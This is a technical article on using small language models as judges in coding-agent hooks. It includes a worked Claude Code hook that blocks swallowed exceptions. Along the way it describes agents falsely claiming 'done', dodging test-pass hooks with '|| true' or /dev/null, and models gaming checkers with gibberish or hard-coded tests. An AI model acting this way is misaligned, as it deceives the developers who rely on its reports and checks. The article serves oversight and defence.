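# Using small language models as judges in coding-agent hooks, and how far to trust them

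## What a judge hook is and why developers use one

A judge hook is an automatic check on a coding agent, which is a language model that reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it signals that the task is done. At a fixed point in that loop, a second language model, usually a small and cheap one, accepts or rejects what the agent has just done. Developers use judge hooks because agents keep repeating the same unwanted behavior, even when the project's written rules forbid it.

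Take an agent that has to fetch a customer's orders from a server. It writes this:

```python
def fetch_orders(customer_id):
    try:
        return api.get(f"/customers/{customer_id}/orders")
    except Exception:
        return []
```

If anything goes wrong in the network call, the `except` line catches the error and the function returns an empty list. The rest of the program then gets the same result whether the customer has never ordered anything or the server is down. Programmers call this swallowing an error, and the project's rules forbid it: "Do not swallow exceptions; let network errors reach the caller." The developer points out the rule, the agent corrects the function, and an hour later it writes the same handler around another call.

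Nick Tune describes a similar habit in a post that O'Reilly republished. When a value is missing, Claude fills in a default to keep the code running, "no matter how much the system prompt tells it not to" (the system prompt is standing text that the model receives before the user's request).

### One edit, from proposal to second attempt

At each step of the agent's loop, the model receives the conversation so far and replies with text or a tool call. A tool call is a request for one action, such as editing a file or running a shell command. The software around the model carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Because the model never touches the files directly, the software can block a tool call before running it.

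The project's rules are in an instruction file, a text file with a name like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that the agent looks for this file when a session starts and adds its content to the prompt, where it stays for the whole session. The rule about exceptions is therefore just more text for the model to consider along with the task and the code. Anthropic says in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that Claude treats the file as "context, not enforced configuration", and that anyone who wants to block an action regardless of what the model decides should use a hook.

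A hook is a check or script that the user defines and the agent's software runs automatically at a fixed point, for instance before every edit or whenever the agent stops. Many hooks are rule-based checks, with fixed logic that gives the same answer to the same input. A text pattern is enough to stop all edits to a file called `.env`. It is much harder to write a pattern that recognizes an exception handler that hides a failure. For decisions that need judgement, Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* describes hooks that put the question to a Claude model instead. That model is the judge, and in the case of the orders function the cycle runs like this:

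1. The agent requests an edit that adds the handler.
2. The software holds the edit back and runs the hook, which sends the judge the proposed code and the rule about exceptions.
3. The judge rejects the edit and gives a reason: the handler returns an empty list on any error, so the caller cannot tell a failed request from a customer without orders.
4. The software leaves the file as it was and passes the reason to the agent.
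5. The agent requests a new edit, this time without the handler. The judge accepts it, and the file changes.

The reason a judge gives for a refusal matters as much as the refusal itself, because it reminds the agent of the rule and identifies the lines that break it.

### The habits developers target

Developers try to catch swallowed errors and several other habits this way. A check has to see more to recognize some of these habits than others.

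| Habit | Example | What a check has to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swallowed errors | The handler above | Usually one edit |
| Needless comments | "Add one to the counter" above a line that adds one to the counter | One edit |
| Skipped tests | A new function, and no test for it | The session, since the test may come in a later edit |
| Work beyond the request | A small bug fix that also restructures the module | The edit and the user's request; for slow growth over many edits, the session |
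| Declaring a task finished without checking | "All tests pass", with no test run since the last edit | The session's record of commands |

There are figures for some of these. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, ran a rule-based scanner over 955 files from AI agents and 955 files by human authors, similar in language and size. The scanner counted 263 exception-handling failures in the agents' files and 185 in the human ones. This is one author's own scanner, and some of what it flags may be intentional, but the direction fits the complaint. (Humans evidently swallow plenty of errors too.)

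*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared comments in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, from December 2024 to July 2025. Comments made up roughly 4% to 8% of the added code in the median pull request from Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code. The median pull request from humans contained no comments, and the same was true for the agents Codex and Devin. All five agents ran on models that are now well over a year old, and a count of comments cannot show how many were needless.

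*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) covers 4,882 pull requests by five agents. When the agents changed code under test, they also changed tests in only 49.6% of cases. Error-handling code was the least tested, with miss rates of up to 86% in Java and 81% in Python. A normal test run may likewise never reach the `except` line in the orders function, so a project can pass all its tests with the swallowed error in place.

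The last habit in the table leaves the least trace in the code, because no file shows whether the agent ran the tests before it announced success. Developers therefore check for it when the agent stops. The blog post *The Stop Hook That Won’t Let Claude Lie to You* gives a minimal version in which Haiku, Anthropic's small model, decides at every stop whether all tasks are complete.

### Do agents follow their instruction files?

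If agents reliably did what their instruction files ask, few people would bother with any of this. Several teams measured compliance in 2026.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested whether an agent would follow a rule too simple to misunderstand, which was to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Over 1,650 Claude Code sessions, the agent never wrote the comment when the configuration file containing the rule was absent. With the file in place, between 60% and 68% of functions carried the comment in the main experiments, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Lengthening the file from 25 to 500 lines made no detectable difference, and neither did moving the rule within it. The task had a much larger effect, with 84% compliance when the agent built a button and 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell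 within a session. The odds were about 5.6% lower for each further function, though the decline was not steady and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis.

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a Python version of the same marker on newer models and varied the wording. It used a stricter standard, passing a session only if every function had the comment. Depending on the wording, Claude Opus 5 passed in 64% to 78% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 5 in 17% to 72%. Two open-weight models stayed below 21% with every wording. A rule that began with "If" had a lower pass rate than a direct order on every model where wording made a difference.

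Sonnet 5 did worst with a rule that began with "Never", but this is weak evidence that prohibitions such as "Do not swallow exceptions" work badly in general. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per style, and the "Never" sentence was close to a double negative ("Never add or modify a Python function without the comment").

A more likely problem for the exception rule is that it goes against what agents do unprompted. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested for this effect by scoring 12 models on 256 rules, labelled by whether they opposed the models' default behaviour. The labels were based partly on running the tasks without the rule. All 12 models scored lower on the rules that opposed the defaults (66% to 79%) than on all rules (72% to 86%). Models broke prohibitions and upper limits about as often as positive demands. The average gap between the two scores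 was just under 6 points, which is smaller than the complaints suggest. But a model judge contributed to 87% of the verdicts, and a second judge agreed with it on only 62% of a small sample. Among the rules that a program could check, the gap was 13 points, though that group also had a different mix of rules.

These are all controlled experiments. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) examined real projects, checking 2,053 instructions from instruction files in public repositories against the changes that agents later made. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the changes where it applied. Most instructions were followed either always or never: agents followed 54.4% every time and 37.3% never.

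Both figures are rough. The median instruction applied to only three changes, so "never" often means "not in three tries". A language model wrote the checking scripts, and in a manually checked sample only 71% of them measured what the instruction required. The most common fault was treating an example from the file as a literal requirement. A script with that fault would fail nearly every change, so some instructions were probably counted as "never" followed because of a bad script. Other scripts were too lenient, which would make compliance look higher than it was.

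The study closest in subject to the orders function is about logging, which means having a program record what it does and what goes wrong. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) found that agents failed to comply with 67% of explicit logging requests. Such requests were rare in their data (4.7%), so the figure is based on few cases.

The studies are decent evidence that an instruction file needs a separate check to back it up, but weaker evidence that the check should be a language model. A short program can perfectly enforce the marker comment rule, for example, and Ouatiti and colleagues themselves suggest deterministic guardrails.

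Practitioners put the complaint more strongly. Tune reports that agents ignore instructions "on a regular basis", and more so as a session fills up with text. In *Claude Code Is a Horrible Scientist*, Carter describes running a business on Claude Code for nine months, during which the number of enforcement hooks grew to 148. Carter's lesson is that "instructions decay, enforcement doesn't". Captain Hook's *Code Quality*, a manual page for a hook-writing library, opens with an agent that keeps leaving catch-all exception handlers in the code. These accounts are anecdotes from people who write hooks, the ones whom the problem annoyed most, and Carter had Claude itself compile the account of the business.

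The practitioners give a reason to use a model, which the studies do not. Tune recommends fixed rules wherever they work, but points out that a fallback value is sometimes correct. Returning an empty list is reasonable when a shop's "you may also like" panel fails to load, but not when a customer's orders fail to load. The error handlers for the two cases can be identical, so a rule that checks only the handler's code can't tell them apart.

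### Where model judges came from

Using one language model to assess another's output became popular in 2023, when researchers needed a cheaper alternative to human raters for grading chatbots' answers. Software researchers soon adopted it. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of model judges in software work: one from 2023, 15 from 2024 and 26 from 2025 up to August. In most of these studies, the models judged generated code.

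A judge in a hook has a harder job than most of these. A benchmark judge can compare two answers or check one against a correct solution, but a hook's judge usually has only one edit and a rule, and the agent has to wait for the verdict. Each error also matters more. Huang and colleagues could tolerate an unreliable judge because they used the same one for every model and drew their conclusions from patterns across thousands of verdicts. In a hook, each verdict takes effect on its own, so a wrong one either stops good work or lets bad code into the project.

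### Four terms for a judge's errors

A false rejection happens when the judge blocks acceptable work. For example, the judge might reject the agent's handler for the "you may also like" panel as a swallowed error, even though the developer wants an empty list there. The false-rejection rate, which statisticians call the false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable edits that the judge blocks.

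A miss is the opposite error, where the judge accepts work that breaks the rule. For example, the agent might log the failure but still return the empty list, and the judge might mistake the logging for proper error handling. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of violations that the judge accepts.

Precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are right. If the judge blocks ten edits and six of them did swallow an error, its precision is 60%. Low precision affects the developer directly, because every wrong rejection wastes time and may push the agent to spoil good code. Even so, precision can be very low without anyone noticing. When Carter audited hooks against their own logs, none of about 8,000 alarms was correct, a precision of zero.

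The base rate is the share of all edits that break the rule, whether or not the judge catches them. If an agent makes 500 edits and five of them break the rule by swallowing an error, the base rate is 1%. The judge could wrongly reject any of the other 495, so even if it rarely blocks good edits, most of its rejections can be wrong.

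## Choosing between a fixed rule, a judge, or both

Every edit that goes to a judge is a chance for a false rejection, so it makes sense to give the judge only the questions that nothing simpler can answer. A developer can find them by asking three things about a rule, starting with the cheapest check:

1. Does the violation always contain some recognizable text? A ban on calling `print(` in production code needs only a text pattern.
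2. Does it have a recognizable structure once a parser has broken the code into its parts? A linter can then find it, whatever the spacing or the variable names.
3. Does it show when the program runs? A test can then detect it. For a claim such as "all tests pass", the files that a test run leaves behind will do.

If every answer is no, the rule is a candidate for a judge. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) recommends the same split, with one mechanism for strictly machine-checkable rules and another for rules that need semantic judgement. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) ranks checks on a ladder: exact assertions, linters, slow evidence from tests and deployments, a model judge, and a human's approval. It reserves unattended work for the top two levels, exact assertions and linters, so a judge that blocks edits on its own goes further than the ladder allows.

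Sometimes it is better not to check a rule automatically. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules and sorts them automatically. A rule gets a programmatic check if a program can decide it directly, and a model check if it needs interpretation. If no check proves reliable, the rule stays as guidance for the agent, and if its meaning is unclear, the system shelves it. Before activating a check, the system generates three to nine examples, has a second model call label them without seeing the expected answers, and runs the check on all of them. If the check gets any example wrong, it goes back for revision.

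In a test with six models and 29 checks drawn from one user's history, agents complied 31.6% of the time without the rules, 55.0% with the rules as text and 70.1% with explicit checks. This supports using checks, but the 70.1% figure combines fixed-rule and judge checks, so it doesn't show which kind raised compliance.

A model can also write the fixed rule instead of judging every edit. *Still Manual?* (2026) describes a method for translating a written coding standard into linter settings, and *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026) tests whether models can program a new check from a plain-language description. The developer can read and test the result, then run it on every edit at almost no cost. The Android study warns against showing the model the tests its check must pass, because the model can hard-code those cases instead of implementing the rule.

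### One rule, four checks

"Do not swallow exceptions; let network errors reach the caller" is a useful example because each kind of check can enforce part of it. Take three fixed checks. A text search blocks any edit containing `except Exception`. A syntax-tree check blocks handlers that catch every exception and neither log it nor raise it again. A test makes the network call fail and requires `fetch_orders` to pass the error on. Here is what they do with five handlers:

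| Handler | Right verdict | Text search | Tree check | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orders: catches `Exception`, returns an empty list | Block | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Orders: catches only `ConnectionError`, returns an empty list | Block | Misses | Misses | Blocks |
| Orders: catches `Exception`, logs it, returns an empty list | Block | Blocks | Misses | Blocks |
| Orders: catches `Exception`, logs it, raises it again | Accept | Wrongly blocks | Accepts | Accepts |
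| "You may also like" panel: catches `Exception`, returns an empty list | Accept | Wrongly blocks | Wrongly blocks | Accepts |

The text search takes one line to write, but it also blocks a comment that mentions `except Exception`, since it can't distinguish code from prose. Searching for every `except` would catch the second handler but would also block nearly all error handling.

A syntax tree is the parser's breakdown of the code into nested parts, so a check that uses one can examine the code inside the handler. The example check in Captain Hook's manual flags only a bare `except:` with no exception type, so it would accept the original orders function, which names `Exception`. Astral's *blind-except (BLE001)*, a ready-made rule in the Ruff linter, does flag `except Exception`, but it exempts handlers that raise the error again. It also exempts handlers that log the error with its traceback,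 so it accepts the third handler. An agent whose edit has just been rejected can therefore pass the check by logging the traceback and keeping the empty list.

Extending the tree check to handlers for specific exceptions would catch the second handler. But it would also block a program that catches `FileNotFoundError` at startup and falls back to default settings, which is often what the developer wants.

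The test for the orders function is short:

```python
def test_network_error_reaches_caller(monkeypatch):
    def fail(path):
        raise ConnectionError
    monkeypatch.setattr(api, "get", fail)
    with pytest.raises(ConnectionError):
        fetch_orders(42)
```

The test gets all five cases right, but only because someone has already decided how `fetch_orders` should behave and written that down. When the agent adds a new function around another network call, there is no such test. The existing test also doesn't cover other failures, such as a garbled reply from the server. It can be too strict as well. If the function turns the `ConnectionError` into the project's own `OrdersUnavailable` error, the test fails even though the caller still learns of the failure.

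Tests need a working copy of the program with the edit in place, so they fit a hook that runs after the edit or when the agent stops. If the agent writes the tests, the tests need checking too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of automatic checkers in model training, cites an audit in which 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the known-good fix.

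The remaining option is a judge that answers a question like "Is hiding this error justified here?" It could get all five handlers right without anyone having to decide about each function in advance. But to tell the panel from the orders list, it needs at least the function's name and preferably the code that calls it. If it sees only a helper called `load_items`, it may block a fallback that the panel needs. It may also miss a real violation because the agent has added a comment like "safe default, orders are optional here". *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) similarly describes assessing a code change without running it as needing little set-up, but being less reliable and sometimes sensitive to surface features such as style.

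### The case for rules and the case for judges

Many developers value hooks because they are deterministic. Apache Magpie's *agent-guard* inspects every shell command before it runs and blocks, for example, a GitHub comment that notifies uninvolved maintainers, or a public pull request that names a security flaw before its disclosure. According to its documentation, an agent follows written instructions most of the time, which is good enough for a style preference but not when a single mistake goes out in public under the operator's name. The guard is meant "to be unpersuadable", so it gives the same answer whether the command comes from an honest mistake or from a malicious instruction planted in a bug report. The agent or an attacker can sway a judge, because either may have written the text it reads.

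Like a fixed rule, a judge hook always runs. The software calls it before every edit, however long the session, and includes the rule in its prompt each time. But unlike a fixed rule, a judge can give different verdicts on the same edit. How much this matters depends on how much harm one miss could do. A judge that catches most swallowed errors is worth having if a human will review the code anyway, but catching most commands that could publish a secret is not good enough.

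Mistakes are also easier to repair in a fixed rule than in a judge. In *Fix BLE001 false-positive on raise ... from None*, Kitaev reproduced a false rejection in Ruff with a four-line file and changed the rule to accept the file. If a judge wrongly rejects something, a developer can reword the prompt, but then has to recheck the other cases because the new wording may change those verdicts too.

On the other hand, a repeatable verdict can be repeatably useless. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) ran the rule-based scanner Semgrep on nearly 20,000 C and C++ cases, some with a vulnerability and some with the vulnerability fixed. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the fixed ones. (Telling a flaw from its repair is a hard task, but it is close to what a judge hook has to do when the agent resubmits an edit.)

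The best argument for judges is that nobody can list every form of a violation in advance, so rules tend to grow as people add forms they missed. Ruff's exemption for logging was at first too narrow, and *Allow more logging methods (BLE001)* extended it to further methods and other ways of passing the traceback. Magpie's guard has to recognize a `git` command behind `env` or `nohup`, inside `bash -c "…"`, and even in the spelling `g'i't`, which the shell reads as `git`. An agent can still use its file tools to put the command in a script and run the script later. A judge can often recognize a new form that nobody has described, and its instructions may fit in a paragraph.

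Rules are usually much faster than judges. Magpie's guard returns within a few milliseconds for most commands, whereas a judge takes seconds. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured averages of 2.1 to 109.5 seconds and $0.0011 to $0.12 per verdict, depending on the model and method. At those prices, judging 500 edits would cost between $0.55 and $60. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and some were large, so a small current model should be near the bottom of the range. For a developer who is waiting, the delay is probably a bigger problem than the cost.

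Agents can pass either kind of check without meeting its purpose. *Hooks That Stop the Agent From Claiming "Done"* (Martinelli, 2026) describes a hook that keeps an agent from finishing until the tests have passed. The first version looked for failure messages in the console output. It accepted test runs that were still running in the background, runs with their output sent to `/dev/null`, and runs followed by `|| true`, which hides a failure from the shell. None of these printed an error, so the hook treated them all as successful.

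Martinelli's current hook checks the report files that the test software writes, not the console output. For each required group of tests, the report has to exist, be newer than every changed file, count at least one test and show no failures. If any condition fails, the hook blocks the agent from stopping and gives it the command to run. The hook allows a second attempt to stop in the same turn even if a condition still fails, so that a broken database can't trap the session in a loop.

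The stop hook in the previous section uses Haiku to decide whether the work is complete. Fixed rules can check this, even though it seems to need a judge. Martinelli splits the question into whether the tests ran, which the report files show, and whether the code meets its specification. For the second, the project has a test that requires further tests for every business rule and alternative path in any use case marked "Done". A judge might still be useful for deciding whether those tests check anything meaningful.

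### What happened when both checked the same thing

The closest comparisons on code come from security. Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*, gave ten small C# projects with 63 known vulnerabilities to three static analysers, which examine code without running it, and three language models. Adding up their counts across the projects gives this:

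| Scanner | Findings | Correct | Share of the 63 found | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 21% | 87% |
| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 33% | 81% |
| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 67% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 55 | 87% | 74% |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 48 | 76% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 52 | 83% | 74% |

The models found far more, and their precision was only a little lower. (The paper's average precision for SonarQube is 57%, but its averages count a project without findings as zero.) Snyk Code, which combines rules with machine learning, falls in between. The models were also faster than some of the rules. GPT-4.1 needed 4 to 18 seconds per project, while CodeQL needed more than three minutes. Simple patterns and linters are fast, but not every rule-based analyser is. All three models gave wrong line numbers, which is a reason to have a judge quote the offending code instead.

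*RealVuln* (2026) found a similar gap on real-world code. Semgrep, Snyk and SonarQube all scored below every general-purpose language model on its main metric, which weights finding vulnerabilities much more heavily than avoiding false alarms. But the models differed widely. Grok 4.20 Reasoning was right in 92.7% of its findings but found only 26.3% of the vulnerabilities.

These results probably overstate how well judges would do in hooks. The C# projects contain about six vulnerabilities each in a few thousand characters of code, so a scanner that raises many alarms will often be right. If only 1% of cases had a problem, most of that scanner's rejections would be false. The analysers also ran with general-purpose rules, and a developer who tailors a check to one habit in one project should do better than SonarQube did here. Models' ability to recognize problems that no existing rule describes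 still carries over to hooks.

The comparison is more controlled in mathematics. When developers train a model on math problems, a program checks its answers against the correct ones, and a rule-based checker may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested such checkers on 8,000 answers labelled by GPT-4o, with human checks on a sample. On answers from a strong model, over 99% of those the checkers accepted were correct. But the checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the hardest dataset.

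The researchers then had a small model check only the answers the rules had rejected. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of all accepted answers were still correct. A model trained with the combined checker averaged 57.3% on math benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with rules alone.

The small models were seriously vulnerable to tricks, though. After Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned one of them to be a better checker, a model being trained against that checker learned to get wrong answers accepted by writing a single `{` or a long stretch of gibberish. Even without fine-tuning, one 7-billion-parameter model accepted 61.6% of wrong answers when they were written as a certain kind of explanation. An ordinary coding agent isn't being trained against its hook, so it has far less opportunity to discover such tricks,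 but it still has some because it reads the judge's reasons and tries again.

One study that Gupta and Joshi review tested fixed rules and a model on the same math benchmark. The rules rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. The model did worse on both measures, rejecting 16.2% of correct answers and accepting 33.6% of wrong ones. Other rules and models may err differently, because Gupta and Joshi find that whether a checker errs more by rejecting correct work or by accepting wrong work depends on what it tests and who built it. They cite tests of code, which are also fixed checks, that mostly err by accepting bad programs.

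Part of the math result is reversed for hooks. A math checker rejects whatever doesn't match the right answer, so it can wrongly reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. Because a hook's rule usually describes what is forbidden and accepts everything else, unexpected wording makes it miss violations instead. The edit judge also has no correct answer to compare with.

### Rules first, with a judge for the remainder

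If rules are good at clear cases and models at unclear ones, the obvious design is to apply the rules first and then the model. Du and colleagues tested a version of this at the Chinese technology company Tencent. They asked language models to pick out the false alarms among 433 raised by the company's own static analyser. Developers had already found 328 of them to be false.

With a basic prompt, the models were right about 40% to 55% of the alarms, while calling every alarm false would have scored 76%. The best method also gave the model evidence from static analysis about which paths through the program could occur, which raised accuracy to 93% to 94%. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, but also dismissed 12% to 25% of the real bugs, depending on the model. So a judge that reviews a rule's rejections can remove most of the false ones if it gets the right evidence, but it will also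 let some real problems through.

Captain Hook's example about stray `print` calls combines a fixed rule with a judge. A text pattern first matches `print(` in edits to Python files, excluding test files. A model runs only if the pattern matches, and decides whether the call should have used the project's logger. It is instructed to block only when the case is unambiguous. The developer also limits the judge to two interventions.

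Filtering saves money and also improves the judge's precision. In the earlier example of 500 edits with five violations, suppose a judge catches all five but wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable edits. If it judges every edit, it makes about 25 false rejections, and its precision is 17%. Now suppose that only 50 of the edits contain an exception handler, including all five violations. If the judge receives only those 50, it makes about two false rejections, and its precision rises to 69%. The real gain will be smaller because the remaining edits are harder to judge.

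The weakness is that the judge never gets a chance to catch what the filter lets through. The first layer should therefore be broad. For the exceptions rule, a reasonable arrangement would be:

- Accept an edit without consulting the judge if it contains no exception handler and no call to `suppress`, Python's other way of ignoring exceptions.
- Accept a handler if all it does is log the error and raise it again.
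- Block a bare `except:` and tell the agent to name the exception it expects.
- Send everything else to the judge, including handlers that log the error and carry on.

Even this filter misses code that returns an empty list when the server's status code indicates a failure, because no exception is involved. If that happens often, the developer has to widen the filter or pay for more verdicts.

Dyad's *AI-Powered Claude Code Permission Hooks* describes a working system of this kind, which decides whether an agent may run a command. Dyad, an open-source app builder, uses Claude Code to review pull requests. Two scripts check commands first. The 627-line Python script for GitHub's command-line tool allows read-only commands such as viewing a pull request, denies destructive ones such as deleting a repository, and passes on anything it doesn't recognize. The other script handles Python programs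 and allows little beyond the project's own hook scripts and test runs.

If neither script decides and Claude Code would otherwise ask the user for permission, a third hook sends the request to Claude Sonnet with a written policy. Sonnet answers green to approve the request, red to block it, or yellow to ask the user as usual. It has up to 25 seconds to answer, which is one reason Dyad calls it last. Dyad also says that "rule-based hooks are better when you can write them". The post is evidence that the design is practical, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet's verdicts are good.

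The yellow answer is worth copying where a human is available, because the judge then doesn't have to guess. Anthropic's classifier for agent actions also works in two stages, but both are models. The Claude Code plugin that Zhou and colleagues released is more cautious than Dyad. Its fixed checks can block the agent from stopping, while its model checks only produce alerts that the agent receives later as guidance. Limiting a judge to alerts is a sensible starting point when its error rate is unknown, since a false alert only distracts the agent somewhat, while a false rejection can lose the developer good code.

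## Building the hook and handling its failures

Claude Code is a convenient worked example because it can call a judge without any programming, and because its documentation covers what happens when a hook breaks. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists 33 events that can trigger a hook, from the start of a session to its end. Three of them matter most for judging an agent's work:

| Event | When it fires | Effect of a rejection | Habits it suits |
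| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `PreToolUse` | Before a tool call | Prevents the call | Swallowed errors, needless comments |
| `PostToolUse` | After a tool call has succeeded | Gives the agent a reason, but the change stays | Problems that show only in the finished file |
| `Stop` | When the agent finishes responding | Sends the agent back to work | Skipped tests, work beyond the request, finishing without checking |

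A check for swallowed errors suits `PreToolUse` because the violation usually shows in a single edit. If the judge rejects that edit, the file never changes and the agent has nothing to clean up. But agents often build a change in several steps. An agent might add an exception handler in one edit and the line that re-raises the error in the next, and a judge that sees only the first edit will reject a change that would have been fine once finished.

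A `PostToolUse` hook can examine the finished file on disk, so it also works well for running a linter or formatter. But it can't undo the edit, so the agent has to fix any bad code with another edit. If the session ends before then, the bad code stays in the file.

According to Anthropic, `Stop` fires whenever Claude finishes responding, even if the task isn't done. A judge that checks whether all tasks are complete may therefore reject a turn in which the agent has only paused to ask the user a question. The hook's input includes the agent's last message and a list of background tasks that are still running, which helps the judge recognize a pause. The event doesn't fire when the user interrupts the agent, so the judge doesn't check interrupted turns.

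Checking whether an edit goes beyond the user's request takes extra preparation, because the input to a `PreToolUse` hook contains the edit but not the request. A script can look up the request in the session's transcript file, but Anthropic warns that the file may lag behind the conversation. A `UserPromptSubmit` hook is more dependable because it receives each prompt as it arrives and can save it for the judge. It should save every prompt, since the event also fires for scheduled tasks and reports from background agents, so the latest prompt may not be the user's.

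### Three ways to call a model

A command hook runs a program on the developer's machine. Claude Code sends the program a JSON description of the event and reads its answer. To use a judge, the program calls a model itself.

A developer writes a prompt hook as a question in a settings file, with no separate program. Claude Code sends the question and the event data to a Claude model, which answers in a single call with either `{"ok": true}` or `{"ok": false, "reason": "..."}`. Claude Code uses the model that handles its background work unless the developer names another.

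An agent hook starts a second agent, which can read files and search the code for up to 50 turns before it gives the same kind of answer. Anthropic labels agent hooks experimental and recommends command hooks for production.

| | Command hook | Prompt hook | Agent hook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the judge can see of an edit | Whatever the script sends it | The event data | The event data and any file it opens |
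| Default timeout | 600 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| After a rejected edit | The agent gets the reason | The turn ends, unless `continueOnBlock` is `true` | The agent gets the reason |
| Setting to block the edit if the check breaks | `onFailure` | None | None |

For the rule about exceptions, a prompt hook could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "prompt",
  "prompt": "Block any edit that swallows an exception. Network errors must reach the caller. $ARGUMENTS",
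  "model": "claude-haiku-4-5",
  "continueOnBlock": true
}
```

Claude Code replaces `$ARGUMENTS` with the event data. If the `continueOnBlock` line is left out, it defaults to `false`. A rejection before an edit then stops the edit but also ends the agent's turn. The reason appears only as a warning to the user, so the agent never makes a second attempt. A prompt hook that runs after an edit has the same default. When a hook runs because the agent is about to stop, the agent gets the reason whatever the setting. Ending the turn can be right if someone is watching and the violation is serious, but in an unattended run it leaves the job unfinished.

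Prompt hooks have two other limits. When the agent edits an existing file, the event data contains only the old text and the new text. If the agent changes the `raise` at the end of an exception handler to `return []`, the judge may see a harmless-looking line without the `except` above it. A prompt hook can also answer only yes or no, while a command hook can return `"ask"`, which puts the question to the user like the yellow answer in Dyad's system. If nobody is there to answer, Claude Code denies the call and gives the agent the reason.

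Command hooks are also the best place for the rules-first design. Claude Code runs all the hooks for an event in parallel, and Anthropic notes that one hook's denial doesn't stop the others, so a fixed rule in a separate hook can't prevent the call to the judge. Claude Code's built-in filters can restrict a hook to certain tools and file names, but a filter on the code's content has to be in the same script as the model call.

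### A complete hook for swallowed exceptions

The following configuration belongs in `.claude/settings.json` in the project's main folder, where the whole team can share it:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PreToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "Edit|Write",
        "hooks": [
          {
            "type": "command",
            "command": "python3",
            "args": ["${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}/.claude/hooks/judge_exceptions.py"],
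            "timeout": 30,
            "onFailure": "block"
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The matcher selects two tools: `Edit`, which replaces a piece of text in a file, and `Write`, which writes a whole file. The script, `judge_exceptions.py`, needs Anthropic's Python package and an API key:

```python
import json
import sys
from pathlib import Path

import anthropic

RULE = "Do not swallow exceptions; let network errors reach the caller."

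event = json.load(sys.stdin)
edit = event["tool_input"]
path = Path(edit["file_path"])
if path.suffix != ".py":
    sys.exit(0)

# Work out what the file will contain after the edit.
if event["tool_name"] == "Write":
    new = after = edit["content"]
else:
    new = edit["new_string"]
    count = -1 if edit.get("replace_all") else 1
    before = path.read_text(encoding="utf-8")
    after = before.replace(edit["old_string"], new, count)

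# Accept without the judge if the file handles no exceptions.
if "except" not in after and "suppress" not in after:
    sys.exit(0)

client = anthropic.Anthropic(timeout=10, max_retries=1)
reply = client.messages.create(
    model="claude-haiku-4-5",
    max_tokens=200,
    system=f"Rule: {RULE}\nDoes the new text break the rule? "
           "Reply ACCEPT, or REJECT: and one sentence why.",
    messages=[dict(role="user",
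                   content=f"New text:\n{new}\n\nWhole file:\n{after}")],
)
verdict = reply.content[0].text.strip()

if verdict.startswith("REJECT"):
    print(json.dumps({"hookSpecificOutput": {
        "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
        "permissionDecision": "deny",
        "permissionDecisionReason": verdict.removeprefix("REJECT:").strip(),
    }}))
elif not verdict.startswith("ACCEPT"):
    sys.exit(f"No verdict from the judge: {verdict}")
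```

The script applies its filter to the whole file as it will be after the edit, so it catches the change from `raise` to `return []`. But the judge also has to look at unrelated edits to any file that contains a handler. The question to the judge is a placeholder and needs more careful wording.

When the agent tries to add the handler to the orders function, Claude Code sends the script this event on standard input, the channel through which a program receives data (some fields omitted):

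```json
{
  "session_id": "abc123",
  "cwd": "/home/user/shop",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Edit",
  "tool_input": {
    "file_path": "/home/user/shop/orders.py",
    "old_string": "    return api.get(f\"/customers/{customer_id}/orders\")",
    "new_string": "    try:\n        return api.get(f\"/customers/{customer_id}/orders\")\n    except Exception:\n        return []",
    "replace_all": false
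  }
}
```

The resulting file contains `except`, so the script calls the judge. If the judge rejects the edit, the script prints something like this on standard output:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "The handler returns an empty list on any error, so the caller cannot tell a failed request from a customer without orders."
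  }
}
```

Claude Code then cancels the edit and gives the agent the reason. A denial from a `PreToolUse` hook holds even in the mode where Claude Code doesn't ask the user for permission.

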